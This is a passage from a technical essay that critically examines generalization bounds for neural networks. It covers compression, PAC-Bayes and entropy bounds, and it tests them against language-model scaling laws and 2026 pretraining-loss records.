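Both errors are those of the compressed network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first informative guarantees of this kind for networks of practical size, and calls them far from tight. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved the compression in three steps:

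1. They start from random weights $\theta_0$ and train only $d$ numbers $w$, setting the full weights to $\theta=\theta_0+Pw$, where $P$ is a fixed random matrix.
2. They round the numbers in $w$ to a few shared values, which they also train.
3. They store $w$ with a code that uses fewer bits for the more common values.

For CIFAR-10 the best choice was $d=3{,}500$ with seven shared values. The rounded numbers take at most $3{,}500\times\log_2 7\approx9{,}826$ bits, and storing the values and their frequencies takes 198 more. That makes 1.2 kilobytes, the size that Lotfi and colleagues report. They compared several datasets, choosing $d$ separately for each:

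| Dataset | $d$ | Compressed size | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% |

The bounds use a tighter inequality than the simple one above, due to Catoni. Their order agrees with the difficulty of the datasets.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of that work, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such bounds explain why large networks generalize. Unlike VC dimension, the complexity penalty in a compression bound depends only on the function the network learned, so a network that could fit anything can still have a good bound if training finds a function with a short description.

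This argument passes the random-label test, which parameter counts fail. There are $2^m$ strings of $m$ label bits, but fewer than $2^{m-c+1}$ programs of at most $m-c$ bits. At most a fraction $2^{1-c}$ of the strings can therefore be shortened by $c$ bits, so a network that fits random labels must take about as many bits to describe as the labels do. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take 20.3 kilobytes. Lotfi and colleagues described the true labels in 8.6 kilobytes, including corrections for the network's mistakes. When they shuffled the labels, all their error bounds were 100 per cent.

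Some of Wilson's further evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper calls the bounds surprisingly tight and gives an error bound of 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 as an example. Lotfi and colleagues obtained that bound by training the prior on 80 per cent of the training images, and they got the best result by leaving the trained prior unchanged when they used the other 20 per cent. The bound is then little more than an error estimate on held-out images, and they write that such bounds don't explain generalization. Without data in the prior, their bound is 58.2 per cent.

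Wilson also cites this work, along with later work on language models, for the claim that bounds can tighten as networks grow. But in the CIFAR-10 width sweep by Lotfi and colleagues, the bound loosened as networks grew. Wider networks compressed by a larger ratio, but their compressed size still rose slowly, and the network with the best bound had only slightly more parameters than there were training images. Lotfi and colleagues did reproduce double descent in the bound for ResNet-18 with 20 per cent label noise and $d$ fixed at 35,000, though they expect the bound to worsen again at greater widths even though test error does not.

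### Which term does the work

Zhang and Louis plotted the two terms of the bound separately against the number of training examples. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew. The capacity term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence that is essentially the length of the code here, stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound is tight because of the training error, and that the capacity term is a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

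The published figures support the first conclusion. On CIFAR-10, a compressed size of 1.2 kilobytes makes the square-root term in the simple formula about 0.26, so at least 32 of the bound's 58.2 points must come from training error. Training error contributes even more on ImageNet. The 2018 paper estimated that a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and a size of about 30 kilobytes would have a sharp bound. Lotfi and colleagues got down to 46.3 kilobytes, which makes the square-root term about 0.32, but their bound was about 94 per cent. So around 60 points come from the compressed network's errors on its training images.

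The flat capacity term is less surprising, because it follows from the method. A code for $d$ numbers, each with $L$ possible values, can't take more than about $d\log_2L$ bits, and Zhang and Louis kept $d$ fixed along each CIFAR-10 curve, at 3,500 or 10,000. When Lotfi and colleagues chose $d$ for each dataset, the compressed size was larger for harder datasets, rising from 0.4 to 4.1 kilobytes. A fairer test would choose $d$ again at every training-set size and check whether the code lengthens at the rate the learning curve requires.

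When $d$ is fixed, the square-root term falls as $n^{-0.5}$ on every dataset, so only the training error can distinguish one learning curve from another. A network with 3,500 trainable numbers, trained on 50,000 images, is far from fitting its data. It is on the classical side of the interpolation threshold, where training and test error approach each other as data grows. The bound guarantees the performance of this small network, and Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether anything about the uncompressed network follows from it.

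### No bound is tight for every algorithm and dataset

Tighter bounds may require further assumptions. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound computed only from the training set and the learned model can be uniformly tight when the model class is large compared with the data. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data.

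Suppose $C$ is any measure that bounds the test error of models with no training errors, and an algorithm returns the perfect fit with the smallest $C$. In an overparameterized setting the data don't determine the true labelling function, so this algorithm often returns a model with a high test error, whose $C$ must be at least as large as that error. The true function also fits the data, so its $C$ is at least as large as the returned model's. An algorithm that happened to return the true function would therefore have no test error but a large bound.

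In the quantitative version, if a class's VC dimension $d$ is at least twice the number of training examples, any estimate of the test error misses by at least about ⅛ for some combination of algorithm and data. The ⅛ comes from a case where inputs are drawn uniformly from $d$ points that the class can label in every possible way. Training covers at most half of these points. If the learned model is right on the rest, its error is 0, and if the remaining labels are random, its error is about ¼. The training set and the model are the same in both cases, so any estimate must miss one of the two errors by at least about ⅛.

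Gastpar and colleagues state that the failure affects at least 49 per cent of combinations of algorithm and data source. They argue that the theorem applies to norm-based bounds, the path norm, PAC-Bayes flatness measures and some compression bounds, but they acknowledge that others classify these differently.

Letting the bound depend on the algorithm helps only partly. The label of a parity function depends on whether an even or odd number of chosen input bits are 1. For any algorithm that learns a suitable set of these functions, no estimate is within ¼ of the true error on every source of data. Some networks trained with SGD can learn certain parity functions. Bounds can be tight if they assume something about both the algorithm and the data, so this result doesn't rule out a tight bound for networks trained with SGD on photographs. It also doesn't prevent a loose measure from following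 the learning curve.

### Objections to the audit

A measure of generalization should be somewhat sensitive to the optimizer, because otherwise it could not explain why one optimizer generalizes better than another. Zhang and Louis agree, provided that the measure changes in step with test error. In the MNIST table, the path norm changes in the right direction, since Adam has both the lower error and the lower path norm. But the path norms differ by a factor of about 17,000, while the errors are 1.6 and 2.2 per cent. A theory that used the path norm to explain this difference in error would also have to explain why so large a change in the norm has so little effect. This argument for sensitivity does not apply to the test in which the two networks compute the same function, because their test errors are identical.

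Defenders of post-training measures can also reply that researchers have already fixed the problems of scale. The instability scores partly support this, since the PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to each weight typically varies by only 9 per cent between equally good networks. Zhang and Louis answer that their experiments include such improved measures and still find changes of trend. For example, the scaled and standard PAC-Bayes measures swapped order late in training when Adam's learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01, although accuracy showed no such crossing. However, their comparison of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 includes only the standard measure. Repeating it with the scaled one would test whether a stable measure can also follow changes in the data.

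The marginal-likelihood bound passes the tests on optimizers and training time by construction, as a constant would. The comparison between datasets is a harder test, and the bound ranked the three datasets correctly, with roughly the right slopes. But Zhang and Louis computed it on two-class versions of the datasets, which don't match the tasks in the PAC-Bayes plots. If a rescaling-invariant post-training measure kept following the test error where a Gaussian process is a poor model of the network, and the bound did not, they would count that as evidence for the measure.

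## Generalization bounds for language models tested on scaling laws

Most of the networks in the earlier tests were image classifiers, trained until they made no mistakes on their training images. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, language models instead learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They train on up to trillions of tokens, usually using each one once. The loss is the log loss averaged over these predictions, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the correct token.

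### The Kaplan and Hoffmann laws

In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors reported that the lowest loss a language model can reach with a given amount of training computation follows a power law over many orders of magnitude. They advised putting most additional computation into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind found that many recent models had seen too little text for their size. They fitted the loss of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, with

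$$R(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms make up the reducible loss. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, doubling the model size halves the data. At the best split, a small shift in either direction lowers one term as much as it raises the other, so $\alpha A/N^\alpha = \beta B/D^\beta$. If the exponents are equal, the two terms are equal too, and both $N$ and $D$ should grow as the square root of the computation.

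Hoffmann's team tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), training it took the same computation as training Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses a data exponent of 0.37 and an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio. If the size exponent is also 0.37, the fitted form gives Chinchilla equal size and data terms, each $t$. Gopher's size term is $4^{-0.37}t = 0.60t$, and its data term, with 4.7 times fewer tokens, is $1.77t$. Gopher's reducible loss should be about 18 per cent higher than Chinchilla's, although Gopher is four times larger. Chinchilla did outperform larger models of its time, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

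The exponent of 0.37 corrects the 0.28 that Hoffmann's team published. When Besiroglu and co-authors reconstructed the data from the published plots in 2024, the original constants fitted it poorly. Ten times as much text reduces the data term to 52 per cent of its value with an exponent of 0.28, and to 43 per cent with 0.37. With the refitted constants, the square-root rule also holds within statistical error. On the compute-optimal path, a hundred times more computation then means ten times the parameters and ten times the text, and the reducible loss falls to 43 per cent of its former value.

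### Training loss in a single pass

A model's loss on a token it reads for the first time, computed before its weights update on that token, is a loss on new data. The training loss recorded during a single pass is therefore already a test loss, measured slightly before training ends. There is a generalization gap only if the finished model does better on tokens it has read than on new ones. Finzi and colleagues note that for language models trained for few passes, this gap is extremely small compared with both the irreducible loss and the error left in fitting the training data.

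The data term $B/D^\beta$ therefore measures little about overfitting. In a single pass through the data, doubling the text also doubles the training, and the training loss falls along with the test loss. The image networks in the learning-curve experiments reached zero training error at every sample size, so their test error equaled the gap between training and test error, and one curve tested theories of both. A scaling law for language models tests theories of the loss, but a theory of the gap only has to explain why the gap is close to zero.

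Finzi and colleagues also argue that the gap must shrink at least as fast as the error on the training data, because otherwise it would eventually dominate the test loss, which nobody has observed. But the gap could shrink more slowly and still not dominate at any dataset size tested so far, which weakens the argument considerably. For example, if the training error above the irreducible loss is 0.5 nats and falls as $D^{-0.37}$, while the gap is 0.01 nats and falls as $D^{-0.2}$, the gap would catch up only after a ten-billion-fold increase in data.

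### Why the fits have no peak

The Hoffmann formula cannot produce double descent, because both of its terms fall steadily whatever the constants are. It can still fit language models well without contradicting the double-descent experiments, because the peak appears near the interpolation threshold and a language model with a training loss of about 2 nats is far from it. The Transformers that did show a peak had trained for a long time on only 4,000 or 18,000 translated sentences. Repeating a small body of text many times during training would move a model towards the threshold, and a law fitted to single passes might no longer predict its loss.

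Whether language models count as overparameterized depends on whether their training data is counted in tokens or documents. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fitted polynomials to noisy samples and found that the error depended heavily on the degree below the interpolation threshold, while any sufficiently large degree worked above it. They conclude that the overparameterized regime is the only feasible choice for models so expensive that developers train them only once. But a compute-optimal model has 20 training tokens for every parameter, and according to Finzi and colleagues it also has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The token count is the better guide to whether a model could fit its data exactly, because the model has to predict every token. By that count, compute-optimal models lie below the interpolation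 threshold.

Existing scaling laws leave double descent out, as Boopathy and Fiete (2024), in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, point out. They propose one account of both. In a simplified model, they prove that the learned function depends approximately on the product of model size and training time, so a larger network is simply further along the same course. They then follow the error of a linear model over time. If the directions in the data do not interact, it is

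$$\text{error}(t) = \sum_i \left[S_i^2\,e^{-2\eta\sigma_i^2 t} + N_i^2\left(\frac{1-e^{-\eta\sigma_i^2 t}}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ in the data, and $S_i$ and $N_i$ are the signal and the noise along it. Training learns strong directions first. Suppose a strong direction ($\sigma=1$) contains only noise of size 1 and a weak one ($\sigma=0.1$) only signal of size 2. With $\eta=1$ the error starts at 4, climbs to about 4.7 at $t=3$ as the model absorbs the noise, and falls to 1 as it learns the signal. With many directions and little noise, the decaying exponentials can add up to something close to a power law. One formula can therefore give a smooth scaling curve or a peak, depending on where the noise lies.

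Boopathy and Fiete confirmed the trade-off between size and training time on three image datasets, but only with SGD and only after defining size as the cube root of the parameter count. With Adam, the training time needed to start generalizing fell and then rose as size increased. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its relatives, so the account remains untested for those models.

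### Compression bounds for whole documents

Compression bounds gave informative guarantees for image classifiers, but they are harder to apply to text for two reasons. The log loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Neighbouring tokens also depend on one another, while the theorem needs independent examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one example and mixed a small share $a$ of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, every token then has a probability of at least $a/V$. For 50,000 tokens and a share of 1 per cent, the worst possible loss is about 22 bits. The bound then has the same form as the simple compression bound for image classifiers, except that $m$ counts documents instead of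 training images and the square root is multiplied by the range of the loss.

Because $m$ is small compared with the number of weights, the compressed model has to be tiny. As with the image classifiers, Lotfi and colleagues started from random weights and trained and stored only a short vector of numbers. In the language models, this vector generates pairs of thin matrices, and the products of these pairs are the only changes to the weights.

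They applied the method, which they call SubLoRA, to a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on 9 billion tokens of web text:

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text | Typical probability of the correct token on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed with SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 1 in 20 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 1 in 50,000 |

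The bound of 12.12 bits is non-vacuous because it beats random guessing, but it applies to a model that often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model is far better, but its bound is several times worse than random guessing. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each sequence, the bounds got worse, so the measure responds to structure in the data.

Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models obtain better bounds on the same data, and take this as evidence against the idea that large models merely repeat their training text. The bounds for five sizes were 12.12 bits at 124 million parameters, 11.96 at 354 million, 11.95 at 458 million, 12.10 at 773 million and 12.01 at 849 million. All four larger models have better bounds than the smallest, but by at most 1.4 per cent, and the bounds do not improve steadily with size. The bound on how often the correct token is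 missing from the model's top 100 guesses rose slightly, from 58.34 to 58.89 per cent. The smallest model was tuned most thoroughly, so more tuning may improve the bounds for the larger ones. The bounds are nearly flat across these sizes, whereas under the scaling law the loss of ordinarily trained models falls as size increases.

### Bounds along the compute-optimal path

A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), uses tokens instead of documents as data points. Because the number of tokens $D$ is far larger than the number of documents $m$, extreme compression is no longer necessary. The paper bounds the average loss that would result if each training token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same. This guarantee is narrower because it covers new continuations of the training text but not new text.

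Finzi and colleagues sharpened the token-level bound and asked how it moves as models grow along Hoffmann's optimum. They round each weight to $b$ bits. The resulting model, with its predictions smoothed, satisfies

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{rounding gap},$$

with $C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$. The complexity $C$ is the stored information per training token. $C\ln V$ multiplies it by the loss of random guessing, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, $\sqrt{2C}$ pays for the smoothing, and the rounding gap is the training loss that rounding adds. The earlier token-level bound had a leading term proportional to $\sqrt C$. At $C = 0.14$ and with $\ln V$ as the range of the loss, that term is about 2.9 nats, compared with 1.5 for $C\ln V$.

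Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They picked the versions closest to 20 tokens per parameter and rounded the weights to four bits. The largest model did not survive the rounding, so they left it out. They fitted the variation term as $\Sigma \approx 0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}$. These figures give the following values, in nats per token:

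| Term | 100 million parameters | 5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $C\ln V$ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Smoothing, $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Loss variation, $\Sigma\sqrt C$ | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Rounding gap | a fraction of a nat | smaller |

The bound is far from vacuous, since the training loss is about 2 nats and random guessing gives a loss of about 11. It also decreases with scale. But its two largest terms depend on the number of parameters per token, which is constant on the compute-optimal path, so the bound's allowance for the gap between training and test loss stays above 2 nats at every size, while the real gap is close to zero. Most of the decrease comes from the training loss, which is an input to the bound, and the smaller terms contribute a few tenths of a nat. The paper's title is fair if "generalize better" means that the upper bound on test loss decreases, but this doesn't prove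 that the gap itself shrinks.

For the complexity to shrink, the information in the weights has to grow more slowly than their number. Finzi and colleagues estimate that information from the training run. Imagine a sender who transmits the training text token by token, encoding each with the current model, while the receiver trains an identical copy on what has arrived. The total code length is the sum of the losses along the way. Subtract what the finished model would need to encode the same text, and the remainder estimates how much the model has learned from it:

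$$\text{information} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{D}\big[\text{loss before reading token } k - \text{final model's loss on token } k\big].$$

If the loss follows the data term $B\,k^{-\beta}$, the first part sums to $\frac{B}{1-\beta}D^{1-\beta}$ and the second to $B\,D^{1-\beta}$, so the difference is $\frac{\beta B}{1-\beta}D^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.37$, the information grows as $D^{0.63}$ and the complexity per token falls as $D^{-0.37}$, the same rate as the loss.

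On the Pythia models, the estimate was about $6\times10^5\,N^{0.5}$ bits. That is 19 bits per weight at a billion parameters, which is worse than storing each weight in four bits, and 1.9 bits per weight at a hundred billion. The estimate drops below four bits per weight at roughly 20 billion parameters, beyond the largest model in the family. Even above that size, the smoothing term would dominate the bound and fall only as $D^{-\beta/2}$. Ten times more data would reduce it to 65 per cent of its previous value, while the data term of the loss would fall to 43 per cent. Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss could remove the smoothing term.

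This argument is close to the marginal-likelihood argument, where the capacity was a running total of past errors, and it has the same limitation. The bound has the right exponent because the exponent comes from the measured training curve, so the agreement is not evidence that the theory explains the law. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not show why the complexity is low. The proof also has a gap. The subtraction is valid only if no program with access to the finished model could encode the text more briefly than the model's own predictions do. Finzi and colleagues use the model's code length as an estimate of this shortest possible encoding.

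### A bound without a model

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, go furthest in removing the model from the bound. They bound the generalization gap using the Rényi entropy of the data source, which measures how evenly the source spreads its probability. For $M$ equally likely examples, the entropy is $\ln M$. The result holds for any bounded loss and any algorithm whose output does not depend on the order of the examples. The amount of data it requires grows as the exponential of the entropy.

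The bound accounts for random labels because replacing each image's fixed true label with one drawn uniformly from ten adds $\ln 10$ to the entropy, which multiplies the required data by ten. For text, the bound requires an impossibly large amount of data if each document counts as one example. A source of equally likely 1,000-token documents with only 1 nat of entropy per token has about $10^{434}$ distinct documents. Language models learn from vastly less data because documents share structure, which a count of distinct documents doesn't reflect.

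The bound does not include the number of parameters, so it is the same at every width. It cannot follow a double-descent peak or reproduce the model-size term in Hoffmann's law. This does not refute the bound for models trained in a single pass over the data, because the generalization gap it limits is near zero at every size.

### Changing recipes and the 2026 acceleration

The constants in a scaling law are specific to the training text, architecture and optimizer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold. They compared benchmark scores because losses are not comparable between models trained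 on different text. If the gain carried over to loss, it would halve the reducible part of the loss without extra computation.

Patel and Han write that frontier models train up to a hundred times past Hoffmann's compute-optimal point, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. If that means 2,000 tokens per parameter, and the weights can still be rounded to four bits, $C\ln V$ and the smoothing term in the bound of Finzi and colleagues together fall from 2.0 nats to 0.07. The bound would then be tight because developers chose small models to reduce running costs, which has little to do with why large models generalize.

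In November 2026, OpenAI published the first long record of pretraining loss from a leading laboratory. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this loss as a shared measure for safety standards and released figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token. In an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

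A fixed recipe on the compute-optimal path cannot produce that speedup. Its reducible loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.185, so if computation grows exponentially at a steady rate, the loss falls by less each year. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast from the same level, a developer whose computation had been growing fourfold a year would need it to grow by a factor of $4^{7.1}$, or nearly 19,000, each year. Either the recipe improved sharply, or OpenAI had been well off the path before 2026. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that both happened, because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computation at once. The loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account.

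Part of the break could come from the measurement, though *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, considers such an artefact unlikely. The post mentions the small held-out sample and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which the chart may not correct for. The split matters because loss is an average per token. A passage with a total loss of 225 nats has an average loss of 0.90 if it is split into 250 tokens, and 1.00 if it is split into 225.

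OpenAI's record does not show that the exponents have changed, because its horizontal axis is the date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training computation. Without $N$, $D$ or the recipe for each model, nobody can tell a steeper curve from a lower one. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied in December with the loss curve of Anthropic's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that curve is also plotted against time.

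If new recipes only lower the constants $A$ and $B$, a generalization measure calibrated on the older fits still passes if it has the right slope, although any absolute loss computed from the 2022 constants will be too high. If the recipes change the exponent $\beta$, a measure tuned to 0.37 fails on slope too. The evidence from smaller networks is mixed. Hestness and colleagues found that changes of architecture and optimizer barely moved the exponent, whereas D'Amico and colleagues found that it more than doubled from one image architecture to another. A fair test therefore needs a new sweep over model size and data within a single recipe, with the measure and the loss computed on the same models. Pythia's public data and saved model versions make this possible for a recipe from 2023.
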